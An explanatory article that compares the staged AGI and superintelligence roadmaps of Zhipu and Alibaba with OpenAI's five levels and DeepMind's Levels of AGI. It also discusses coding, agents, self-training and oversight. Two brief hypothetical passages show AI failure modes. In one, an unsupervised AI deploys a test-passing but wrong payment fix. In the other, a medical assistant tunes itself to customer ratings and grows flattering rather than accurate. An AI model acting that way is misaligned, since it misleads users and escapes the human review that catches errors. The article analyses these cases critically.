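# AGI roadmaps of Chinese large-model companies

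## The companies and the Western ladders they answer

An AGI roadmap is an announced sequence of steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Some roadmaps extend to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. A ladder is a roadmap with named levels that developers intend to reach in order. Google DeepMind published a scheme of levels in 2023, and OpenAI's became public in 2024. Several Chinese developers of large AI models have announced their own roadmaps since 2024.

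A roadmap can serve three purposes. It can define the goal, so that outsiders can tell whether a company has reached it. It can order the steps, which amounts to forecasting which abilities have to come first. It can also mark where a developer stands now. A roadmap may do only some of these. OpenAI's levels gave an order and a current position but didn't make clear which level counted as AGI.

### The companies

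Three of the Chinese companies have announced staged paths to AGI. Zhipu, a Beijing firm founded in 2019 according to TechNode, grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University, where its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor of computer science. It develops the GLM family of models and uses the name Z.ai abroad. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and by June its market value had passed HK$1 trillion, according to 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026).

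Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen models. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out three stages to superintelligence in a speech that also put Alibaba's investment in AI infrastructure at 380 billion yuan over three years. Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* gives the speech in English. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded the Shanghai start-up StepFun in 2023. The company has concentrated more than most of its rivals on models that handle images, sound and video.

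DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax pursue AGI without a published ladder. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, became famous worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, spoke in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. MiniMax, a Shanghai company listed in Hong Kong, earns much of its money from applications. *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, contrasts MiniMax's reliance on revenue with Zhipu's decision to present itself to investors as an AGI research company.

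### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its staff a five-level classification on 9 July 2024. Bloomberg reported it two days later, according to PYMNTS. The wording below follows the summary in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can help with invention.
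5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of a whole organization.

OpenAI describes a reasoner as a system that handles basic problem-solving tasks as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools, and an agent as one that can spend several days acting for a user. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were on the first level and close to the second. Two months later, the company released o1, its first model trained specifically to reason.

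Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the term AGI appears nowhere on the list. The list also omits superintelligence. OpenAI had long defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A reader could match that definition to the fourth level, the fifth, or a sixth that OpenAI had not described. The omission of AGI also mattered commercially, because under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point. Goldman suspected that vagueness suited OpenAI, because being close to the second level made the company look neither behind its rivals nor alarmingly far ahead.

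Axios raised a different objection, that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI itself. This is a fair criticism of the second level, because doctoral training differs greatly between chemistry and history, and OpenAI's reported wording did not specify which problems counted or how many a system had to solve.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Eight months earlier, in November 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had taken another approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works. It should cover both how well the system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but no physical ones. It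 should not require the system to have been deployed. Its tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, and it should mark stages along the way instead of a single endpoint.

The resulting scheme has two dimensions. Performance is how capable a system is compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that level. The examples come from the paper, and the last column shows the position in 2023.

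| Level | Performance threshold | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human labour |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
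| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none (this would be ASI) |

The fourth level was called "Virtuoso" until a September 2025 revision renamed it. Percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. In 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays at the competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them as emerging overall because they were unreliable at mathematics and facts.

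"Levels of AGI" describes its second level, "Competent AGI", as the closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, fits the fourth level better. Two people could therefore use "AGI" for goals two levels apart.

The DeepMind paper rates autonomy on a separate six-level scale. At level 0 a person does everything. At levels 1 to 4 AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work with human guidance, and at level 5 it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users still choose among them. They may use a very capable system only as a consultant because the task is risky or because somebody wants to learn by doing it. The scale covers AI acting without human direction, so Axios was wrong about DeepMind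 when it wrote that neither Western scheme took account of this.

The two schemes also use the word "agent" for different levels. OpenAI uses it for the middle level of its scale. Morris and colleagues reserved it for full autonomy, which they expected to become workable with Exceptional AGI or ASI. Because abilities develop unevenly, they allowed that a system might be ready for considerable autonomy earlier in the few tasks it does best. A company's claim to have reached the agent stage is therefore ambiguous unless the company explains which kind of agent it means.

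The 2023 paper gave exact percentiles but no test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks should make up the general column or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but somewhat below 100%. DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divided cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They proposed giving AI systems and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then plotting where each system falls in the human distribution for each faculty.

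The new framework compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, whereas the 2023 levels compared them with adults skilled at the task. In mathematics, for example, the median of the first group is a much lower bar than the median of the second. Burnell and colleagues also judged that existing benchmarks left large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so the framework was still a plan for measurement when they published it.

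### Kinds of ability and degrees of performance

Each level on OpenAI's list describes a different kind of thing AI can do: talk, reason, act, invent, or run an organization. DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs tasks, and the same tasks can appear at every level.

If one system books travel correctly three times in ten and another nine times in ten, both could count as agents on a ladder that classifies systems by kind, because both take actions. They may be several levels apart on a scale that measures performance. A developer can claim a rung on the ladder by showing one impressive example, but to claim a level on the performance scale it needs a set of tasks, a human comparison group and a pass mark.

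The order of the levels also has a different basis in the two ladders. DeepMind's Expert level must come after Competent because a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them. OpenAI's placement of agents before innovators is a prediction about technology that could turn out wrong. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was helping scientists make discoveries before ChatGPT existed, though it cannot hold a conversation. OpenAI presumably had general-purpose systems in mind, which would rule AlphaFold out, but generality is then an unstated condition on every level, and the list has no measure of it.

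OpenAI's ladder is organized by kinds of ability, but its second level also specifies a degree of performance, the doctorate. The Chinese roadmaps also consist mainly of kinds of ability, with a comparison with humans at the top of Zhipu's and Alibaba's. When a company reports that it has moved up a stage, it is usually reporting a new kind of ability, which may or may not be reliable.

### Four technical terms

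Pretraining is the first and largest stage in building a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. Tang put the usual training data for large Chinese models at 30 to 50 trillion tokens. With each error, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model. According to *智谱回应"只会后训练"质疑* (可, 2026), Zhipu finished pretraining the base model for its GLM-5 series, which has about 745 billion parameters, in January 2026. Zhipu then used the same base for GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, improving them mainly through later stages of training.

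One of those later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because it offers verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check. Tang's examples were whether a program runs, whether it passes its tests and whether a bug is gone. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu did more reinforcement learning and replaced some programming exercises with longer engineering jobs. It had the same architecture and size as GLM-5.2, and its rate of finishing jobs from start to end rose by more than 50% on a coding test that Zhipu built itself.

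An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山"* (2026) reports that Tang compares today's models to a knowledgeable adviser who answers one question at a time, and future ones to an employee who takes a goal and works alone for hours or weeks. To find a security flaw in software, for example, an agent has to read the code, set up a copy of the program, try several ways of attacking it, discard false alarms and confirm what is left. Tasks of this length are called long-horizon tasks, and they require both planning and recovery from mistakes, since an early error can spoil everything that follows.

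A multimodal model handles images, sound or video as well as text. It can, for example, find the settings button in a screenshot of a phone. In a talk that 量子位 (2024) wrote up, Zhang Fan, then Zhipu's chief operating officer, compared the text model to the brain, the multimodal model to the eyes and the agent to the hands.

### Timeline of the Chinese announcements

- **2024:** StepFun begins to describe a route to AGI through multimodal models and world models, which predict how an environment changes.
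- **December 2024:** 量子位 publishes Zhang's account of Zhipu's first five-level ladder, from its MEET 2025 conference.
- **Mid-2025:** At BEYOND Expo, a technology fair, Zhang places Zhipu's path alongside OpenAI's levels. TechNode, reporting the talk, dates those levels to 2023, a year too early.
- **24 September 2025:** Wu presents Alibaba's three stages at the company's annual Yunqi conference.
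- **10 January 2026:** Two days after Zhipu's stock market listing, the company and Tsinghua University host AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. Tang, Yang, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team and Yao Shunyu of Tencent give talks there, according to ChinaTalk.
- **11 July 2026:** Tang sends Zhipu's staff a letter announcing the "Touch High" plan for AGI research, which TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) covered in English.
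- **31 August 2026:** Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, describes a second sequence of five stages at the company's half-year results meeting, as 可 reported.
- **2 November 2026:** Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that Tang has named recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, as a critical path to AGI.

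## Zhipu: from language to self-learning

Zhipu's roadmaps start from a language model and add abilities one level at a time until it amounts to AGI. Each new ability relies on the ones below it. For example, a model that reasons badly will choose the wrong tools, and a model that can't judge its own work accurately will need human supervision however good its tools are. Zhipu has set out two ladders, each with five levels. The December 2024 ladder lists mental abilities such as reasoning and self-learning, and the August 2026 ladder lists kinds of work that a customer can buy.

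### The ladder of December 2024

Zhang Fan presented the earlier ladder at the MEET 2025 conference. According to the transcript from QbitAI (量子位, 2024), people kept asking him whether large models had slowed down and what stage they had reached. He noted that OpenAI had already divided the path to AGI into levels, and he gave Zhipu's own understanding of that path.

1. Language: the model understands and produces text. Zhang said that Zhipu already did this very well and that models could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine.
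2. Complex problem-solving: the model breaks a hard question into parts before it answers. Zhang's example was OpenAI's o1. He compared the change to a move from System 1 to System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for quick intuition and slow, deliberate thought. He listed this among the abilities that Zhipu had been exploring, but gave no score.
3. Tool use: the model gets information from outside and acts on it. In function calling, for instance, it turns a user's need into a request to another program, which sends back data. Zhipu had also released an agent that operated the screens of phones and computers as a person would. Zhang said that it could carry out tasks of several dozen steps across different apps.
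4. Self-learning: the model improves without people supplying the answers. Zhipu was trying to reach this level with projects called GLM-Zero and GLM-OS, which Zhang did not describe.
5. Surpassing humans: AI investigates ultimate questions, such as the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang reported no progress here.

Apart from the Turing test, Zhang gave no test or pass mark for any level. He said only that the steps before the last had all seen some progress, more or less. That claim is weak because it leaves open whether a model has to finish one level before developers can start on another.

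Zhang argued for the self-learning level by picturing human intelligence as a horizontal line and machine intelligence as a curve rising towards it. People push the curve up by labelling data, which means writing good answers for the model to imitate or marking which of its answers are right. When the curve reaches the line, people no longer know more than the model. Zhang asked how they would label data then, and where the model would get further knowledge. If nobody can supply the answers, the model has to learn without them.

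The limit is real, but models reach it at different points in different tasks. People can often check an answer that they could not have produced. An engineer who has spent a week failing to find a fault can confirm in minutes that someone else's repair works, so her judgement can still guide a model that finds faults better than she does. In other tasks, human labels become inadequate early. According to Deep News' *Zhipu Founder Tang Jie*, an account of Tang's January 2026 talk, human feedback was noisy and covered too few situations, and by 2025 developers had begun building environments that gave models feedback automatically. Models still fell short of people at much ordinary work at the time, so self-learning doesn't have to wait until they match humans, as Zhang's picture suggests it does.

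Zhang admitted that the fifth level did not yet have a very clear definition, only a direction. Scientific discovery is also an odd measure of surpassing humans, because a system could discover a law of physics and still run a shop worse than most people. TechNode's *Beyond Expo 2025* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 Zhang aligned Zhipu with a route from basic dialogue to "collective intelligence", so the highest level had apparently changed within six months.

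### Tang Jie's account of the path

In January 2026, on the day Zhipu listed on the stock market, Tang told staff in a letter that the company would soon release GLM-5 for more complex real-world tasks, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later, at the AGI-Next summit, he compared the history of large models to the way a child learns. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that children first read books and memorize facts, then gradually learn mathematics, deduction and abstraction.

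Deep News gives approximate dates for these phases. Around 2020, developers used more data and computing power to give models basic knowledge, such as the capital of China. Around 2022, they turned to reasoning and understanding users' intentions, relying on large amounts of human feedback. By 2025, they were experimenting with environments where a model explores for itself and a computer checks the results. Tang matched the phases with tests. Models learned arithmetic in 2021 and 2022, and in 2023 and 2024 they began to answer graduate-level questions and repair real software. In 2025, their scores rose quickly on HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a test whose questions are too obscure for a web search to answer.

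Zhipu put so much effort into those environments partly because one of its models had failed to build a working computer game. After the company released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent abilities, on 28 July 2025, users asked it to build a version of *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single prompt. The game had to keep score, let the player choose plants and send zombies in from the right, with working underlying logic. GLM-4.5's version had many bugs. Zhipu's researchers then collected many programming environments and used them for reinforcement learning, along with some examples to imitate. Tang reported very good scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing faults in real software projects.

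During this training the model learned by running its code, finding what failed and trying again. Tool use and self-learning are separate levels on Zhang Fan's ladder, but here the model taught itself through tool use.

Tang then described three abilities that people have and models lack. The first was "sensory integration", or combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception, which most developers had neglected while they worked on text. The second was memory. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang added humanity's written record as a fourth kind, because knowledge that nobody records is lost when the person who has it dies. He wanted models to have all four kinds and to keep learning. The third ability was self-awareness, which would at first mean that a model could explain why it had produced something and what its goals were, and might one day mean consciousness.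 Tang acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether models could become self-aware, but he was somewhat inclined to think they could.

He added that his team had roughly defined five layers of thinking. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, listed what are probably the same five in an interview with the founder of Xueqiu, a Chinese investment site. In the English version, Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, they are learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. Zhang placed current models about halfway through self-learning.

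Zhipu has therefore had a third five-level scheme alongside its two ladders. This one has no level for tools, and self-learning comes third instead of fourth. Its top two levels are very hard to verify because there is no agreed test for whether a model is conscious, however well it performs.

For 2026, Tang planned to keep scaling up known methods while looking for new ones. He wanted model designs that could handle very long inputs, compress knowledge more efficiently and learn continually. He also prioritized sensory integration, which he thought models needed for long tasks on phones and computers. He again expected abilities to arrive in order. AI would first become able to complete long tasks, which would in effect give it an occupation, and only then could it enter the physical world. He also thought 2026 might be an explosive year for AI in science, although Zhang Fan had put scientific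 discovery last on his ladder.

### From the annual results to "Touch High"

Two months later Zhipu published another sequence, this time for software engineering, in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (issued under its English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology). The sequence began with vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. Next came agentic engineering, in which the model plans, tests and revises its work, and then "digital engineers" that perceive their environment and improve themselves. At the end, models would complete long-horizon tasks and stay consistent over many rounds of work. Zhipu predicted this progression for 2026, yet it also claimed to have moved from vibe coding to agentic engineering in 2025. It may have meant the prediction for the whole industry.

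Before August 2026, this was the closest Zhipu's company documents had come to an ordered set of stages. While preparing for its stock market listing, Zhipu had grouped its models under three human faculties (deep thinking, cognition and tool use), but these were unordered product categories.

Tang gave a more complete sequence in a May 2026 post on X, which AI前线's *智谱创始人唐杰透露* (2026) reproduced in full. The baseline was a context of a million tokens, which is about how much text the model could take in at once. Memory and continual learning were prerequisites, and training in environments would bring the breakthrough. He called self-judging, a model's ability to assess its own work, the tipping point, and full self-training the endgame.

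Tang wrote that he used to expect memory, continual learning and self-judging to need major new ideas and years of research, but that engineers were now making progress with tricks. Long contexts and systems that look up stored documents had done much to make up for missing memory. He argued that updating models every week would effectively be continual learning.

That last argument applies to a company's series of models but not to a single agent at work. An employee who discovers on Monday that a customer's database has an unusual structure would remember it on Tuesday. If an agent makes the same discovery, a weekly update helps the following Monday only if the developer has collected that experience, is allowed to use it and has trained the new model on it. Notes in a long context could partly make up for this, but they take up space and don't change the model's underlying skill.

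Tang's "Touch High" letter in July turned most of this sequence into a research programme. According to TechNode, the plan put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialization. It had four priorities, which The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes in more detail:

- Long-horizon tasks, which Tang had identified in May as the year's most likely breakthrough.
- Autonomous agent systems, in which AI assistants become "digital employees" that debate, collaborate, review one another's code and allocate resources.
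- Fully self-training, in which AI systems create new knowledge through self-play, by setting each other tasks and judging the results.
- Extreme safety governance, with constraints that grow stronger as models become more capable. Tang singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of the processes inside a model that lead to its decisions.

Safety was the main addition to the May list. Safety constraints have to advance as fast as the other three priorities, so safety isn't a stage that follows self-training.

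The third priority, self-training, combines the top two levels of Zhang Fan's ladder, self-learning and the discovery of new knowledge. Self-play has a strong record in games such as Go, where the rules determine who has won. It can also work in programming, where tests can check the code. In biology, two models could produce the same false theory, and researchers would need an experiment to test it. Self-training therefore depends on finding a reliable way to check results in each subject.

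### The ladder of August 2026

Zhipu published its second ladder in the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), under its new English name, Z.AI. Each step has a technical threshold.

| Level | What the model delivers | Threshold before the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | a single response, after which the task is over | verifiable results |
| Coding | code that either runs or doesn't | long-horizon planning and recovery from errors |
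| Agent | a completed chain of steps, including tool use and the handling of failures on the way | enough reliability that professionals will review the work instead of redoing it |
| Co-work | a work product that a professional can review, with a price per completed task | the ability to judge whether its own outputs are correct |
| Autonomous AI | continuous work towards long-term objectives without human supervision | none |

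Zhipu insists that a model can reach these levels only in order, and that the business at each level fails if the model isn't capable enough for it. In the first half of 2026, it placed its work between Coding and Co-work. It considered coding "fully traversed". In cybersecurity, it was testing whether its models could do co-work, while law and other fields were still at an early stage. It put the frontier at engineering tasks lasting hours and aimed next for complete jobs lasting days, with several agents handling a whole business process.

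Verifiability, the threshold between Chat and Coding, differs from the other thresholds (planning, reliability and self-judgement) because it is a quality of the task rather than the model. A computer can test a program regardless of how good the model that wrote it is. Verifiability therefore makes more sense as a condition for training. Zhipu chose coding as its way into long tasks because coding tasks are verifiable, and without feedback from verification, developers have nothing to optimize. The company expects the skills a model learns in coding to carry over to cybersecurity, data analysis and other professional work.

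Cybersecurity is the first test of that expectation. By the end of June, Zhipu and several security teams had identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them more than 20 years old. This is good evidence that skill at writing code carries over to finding flaws in it, though the two tasks are closely related. It is weaker evidence for the Co-work threshold. Judging that would require knowing how often security staff could accept a finding after a short review and how often they had to repeat the investigation. Law will be a harder test because contracts can't be checked by running a test suite.

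### One fault at five levels

An invented example shows how the levels differ. Suppose that an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order.

At the Chat level, the shop's engineer describes the problem and the model suggests likely causes, such as a browser resending the payment request after a delay. The model does nothing further, whether or not the suggestion is right. At the Coding level, the engineer gives the model the payment code and a test that reproduces the double charge. The model rewrites the code, and the test passes or fails.

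An agent gets only a customer's complaint about being charged twice. It searches the shop's software for the fault, reproduces it and tries a repair. The repair stops the double charge but breaks refunds. When the refund test fails, the agent undoes its change and tries other repairs until the charge and refund tests both pass. A model that couldn't plan or recover from errors might have stopped at the broken refunds, or kept working on them and lost track of the original complaint.

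At the Co-work level, the model gives a senior engineer everything she needs to approve the repair: an explanation of the cause, new tests and a list of the customers to whom the shop owes money. She reads this in 20 minutes and approves the repair. But if earlier repairs of this kind had often been wrong, she would investigate the fault again from the beginning, and the model would have saved her no time. Whether a model meets Zhipu's threshold therefore depends partly on its track record.

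Autonomous AI has the standing objective of charging everybody correctly, so it monitors the shop's payments, detects the double charges and releases a repair by itself, without waiting for a complaint. The repair might block any second payment of the same amount within an hour. It would pass every test, but a customer could no longer order the same present for two friends. Because no engineer is checking, the model has to recognize that its repair is wrong even though it passed the tests. This is what Zhipu means by a model judging the correctness of its own outputs.

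This threshold brings back Zhang Fan's question of who will label the data once models know as much as people. Zhipu describes a partial answer in its interim results announcement. One model writes solutions, and another reviews and tests them. The solutions then go through four filters: fixed rules check the format and whether the code compiles, an isolated computer runs the code, a model reviews it, and people check a sample. Zhipu concluded that the quality of its training data now depended on how well its models could verify it, rather than on how fast people could label it.

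In the shop example, the faulty repair passes the tests, so the isolated computer would let it through. Only the reviewing model or an occasional human check could then catch it. Zhipu's method is therefore limited by machine judgement instead of human labelling, and the same limit holds back the move from Co-work to Autonomous AI. The method should work better the more fully a test captures what people want from a piece of work, so it should work worst where much of that depends on opinion.

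Zhipu also says that people must continue to assess what its models can do and judge the risks, with independent evaluation by outside institutions. This is compatible with a top level where models work without supervision if people decide which jobs a system may take on and then leave it to do them. Effective oversight would then depend largely on how often people reassess the system.

### What changed between the ladders

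Language became Chat, and tool use became Agent. Complex problem-solving no longer has its own level, presumably because models now reason at every level. Coding and Co-work are new. Self-learning, previously a level for a model to reach, is now the method by which Zhipu hopes to build each new model with the help of the last, under the name "Fully Self Training". Zhipu says early forms of recursive self-improvement have already appeared in this process, though many engineers still take part.

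The top level of the second ladder also no longer requires surpassing humans. A system that kept a company's books for years without supervision could count as Autonomous AI even if it were no better at it than an ordinary bookkeeper. Zhipu's definition of AGI in the same announcement is far more demanding. It refers to the sum of human intelligence and the ability to produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. Zhipu doesn't say how a model would get from unsupervised work to discoveries of that kind, so the second ladder is better described as a route to autonomous work than as a complete route to AGI.

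The new ladder is easier to check, however. In 2024 an outsider could not dispute a claim that Zhipu was working on self-learning. Now anyone who doubts that its models have reached Co-work in law can ask lawyers whether they review the output or redo it. The thresholds still lack numbers, such as how long a task must be or what share of the work professionals must accept. The levels also changed meaning between 2024, when Zhipu was attempting the fourth, and 2026, when it placed itself between the second and the fourth, so the change in position was not a step backwards.

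Zhipu introduced the second ladder without referring to the first, so its reasons for the change have to be inferred from what it said about the new one. Under the heading "Why this order", it defines AGI and observes that every sharp rise in revenue came after an improvement in its models. That is a reason to invest in better models, but it doesn't explain why Coding should come before Agent. The argument from verifiable feedback explains that order. The other evident reason is commercial, because each level corresponds to something customers already pay for. Zhipu's rough estimates run from US$100 billion for Chat, the size of the search market, to US$5 trillion for Co-work, which it equates with spending on knowledge work.

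Zhipu's history doesn't fit a strict sequence. Its agent was operating phones in 2024, well before the company concluded that it had mastered coding. Zhipu could reply that the early agent was not yet good enough at planning and recovering from errors to count as a true Agent. That defence is reasonable, but it weakens the claim about order, because developers could then build something at every level early on, and the ladder would show only the order in which the results become dependable.

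### Two definitions of AGI and a forecast

Zhang Peng sets a much lower bar for AGI than the theory of relativity. He told the founder of Xueqiu that AGI had no authoritative definition and that reaching it was mainly a question of time if it was defined sensibly. He preferred to define it by behaviour, as Alan Turing had done for intelligence. On the view he described, AI counts as AGI when it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities, and developers can work backwards from this goal to the abilities they still need to build. He added, in Geopolitechs' translation, that Zhipu had its own definition, but he did not state a different one.

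Tang, by contrast, wrote in his May post that AGI should equal the collective intelligence of all humans and be able to create something as profound as relativity. He attributed this standard, which almost no individual in history would meet, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On DeepMind's 2023 scale, Zhang Peng's standard, the average human, falls somewhat below Competent AGI, because that level compares AI with adults who are skilled at a task. Tang's AGI belongs near the top, at the level DeepMind equates with ASI, so Zhipu could meet its chief executive's definition and still be far from meeting its founder's.

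Zhang Peng was cautious about superintelligence when Zhipu launched GLM-4.6 in September 2025. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that it could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang Peng thought the idea too vague to date precisely, Reuters reported. He expected that by 2030 AI might surpass humans in one or several respects but would probably still fall far short in many others. Such a system would not meet even his standard for AGI, which is the average human level in all areas.

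## Alibaba: three stages to superintelligence

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made superintelligence his company's goal, while Zhipu's chief executive called it too vague to put a date on. Wu described three stages towards it on 24 September at the Yunqi conference (Apsara in English). Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) gives a full English transcript of the speech, and Afra gives a shorter one. Wu treated AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. He argued that AI can come close to the best human performance by studying what people have written, but has to learn from the world directly to surpass people.

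### What Wu meant by AGI and ASI

Wu defined AGI as a system with humanlike general cognitive abilities, and ASI as one that goes beyond human cognition and improves itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of their routine work, and ASI to provide "super scientists" and "full-stack super engineers" who would work on medicines, new materials, sustainable energy, climate change and interstellar travel. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reported that Alibaba Cloud's strategy was now to develop ASI, while most of the industry was still debating AGI.

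Wu's definition of ASI combines superhuman ability with self-modification, but a system can have one without the other. The definition would exclude an AI that outperformed every human expert but never changed after training. A simple program could rewrite itself every night and still do its job worse than an average clerk. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels avoid this problem because they classify systems only by what they can do.

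Wu also didn't specify which humans ASI has to surpass, so his wording would fit even a system slightly better than one good professional. A DeepMind report of June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, is much more exact. According to a Chinese summary by AI寒武纪, *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告*, the report requires an ASI to do better at almost every task than a team of tens of thousands of experts could after ten years of working together.

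He said that AGI now appeared inevitable and gave three kinds of evidence. In three years, AI had gone from high-school level to PhD level and had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Token use was doubling every two to three months, a 16- to 64-fold increase per year. Investors had put more than US$400 billion into AI in the past year, and he expected the total for the next five years to exceed US$4 trillion.

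Only the first of these is evidence about what AI can do. The other two show that people want AI and will pay for it. That demand makes AGI more likely if existing methods can produce it, but it doesn't show that they can. The Olympiad also tests one of the fields that Wu singled out as unusually easy for AI to learn. His case better supports calling AGI likely than calling it inevitable.

### Learning from people, then assisting them

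Wu called the first stage the "emergence of intelligence". The internet had put nearly all of humanity's knowledge into digital form, and pretraining on that text produced models that could hold a conversation, work out what a user wanted and answer questions, and that gradually learned to reason in several steps. The models picked up these abilities by learning to predict text, without developers programming each one. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a worked algebra problem if it has learned some algebra.

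The label for this stage, "learning from humans", is incomplete, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 were trained partly by reinforcement learning and so also learned from their own attempts. The mathematical results that Wu counted as a high point of the first stage probably came partly from trial and error, which he discussed only under the third stage.

In September 2025, Wu placed the industry in the second stage, "autonomous action." At this stage, people set a goal and the AI breaks it into parts. It uses existing tools or makes new ones to act in the digital and physical worlds, including by calling other programs and operating machines. Wu compared this to the way early humans developed faster once they made and used tools.

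He considered agents to be at an early stage because they mostly handled short, standardized tasks. He thought coding was the ability they most needed for longer ones, because an agent that codes well depends much less on the tools its developers provided. Suppose a delivery company asks an agent to find out why parcels arrive late in one city. The agent has tools for searching the company's records, but none for comparing drivers' routes with the times of road closures. If it can write and test a small program to do that, it can carry on. Otherwise it has to stop and wait for an engineer.

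Wu went further and said that agents able to code on their own could in theory solve infinitely complex problems. This is an exaggeration, because code helps only with the parts of a problem that a computer can work on. If parcels are late because a warehouse manager and a trade union disagree about night shifts, an agent that can describe the dispute accurately may still be unable to resolve it.

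Zhipu and Alibaba both treat coding as central. Zhipu puts it before the agent stage because code can be verified, whereas Wu put it inside that stage because coding lets an agent take on longer work.

The second stage also prepares for the third. Wu thought agents and robots might one day outnumber people, and expected that as they spread through factories, offices and homes, AI would gain access to most real-world situations and the data from them. By this reasoning, a company has to deploy its models widely before it can build ASI. Zhipu's "Touch High" plan, by contrast, put research first.

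### Self-iteration

In the third stage, AI surpasses humans. Wu said that this "self-iteration" needed two things, raw data from the real world and self-learning.

He meant two things by self-learning. First, models would take over the work of AI engineers by building the infrastructure for their own training, improving the data pipelines that collect, clean and prepare training material, and upgrading their own architectures (the basic designs of their networks). Second, models would keep learning while in use. Each interaction would act as a small round of training, and each piece of feedback would adjust the model's parameters. He expected an early form of ASI to emerge after countless such cycles.

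A developer could have either of these processes without the other. A model that designs better models could do all its work inside a data centre, with no sensors or customers. A household robot could learn from every cup it drops while its architecture stayed the same for years. Raw data from the physical world matters a great deal to the robot but much less to the model, at least until the model runs out of improvements it can test on a computer.

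Some of the feedback a model gets from its interactions will be wrong. If customers give a medical assistant higher ratings for telling them what they hope to hear, and it adjusts itself after every conversation, it will become more reassuring and less accurate. Either a person or the model itself has to identify which feedback should count.

### The case for raw data

Wu said AI had advanced fastest in content creation, mathematics and coding. People define the knowledge in these fields and express it in text, such as proofs and programs, so a model that reads the text has the raw data. In most other fields, and in the physical world generally, models have mainly what people have noticed and summarized, which Wu called second-hand data. A model that learns only from summaries will struggle to find anything their writers missed, so he concluded that it needs the raw data to go beyond them.

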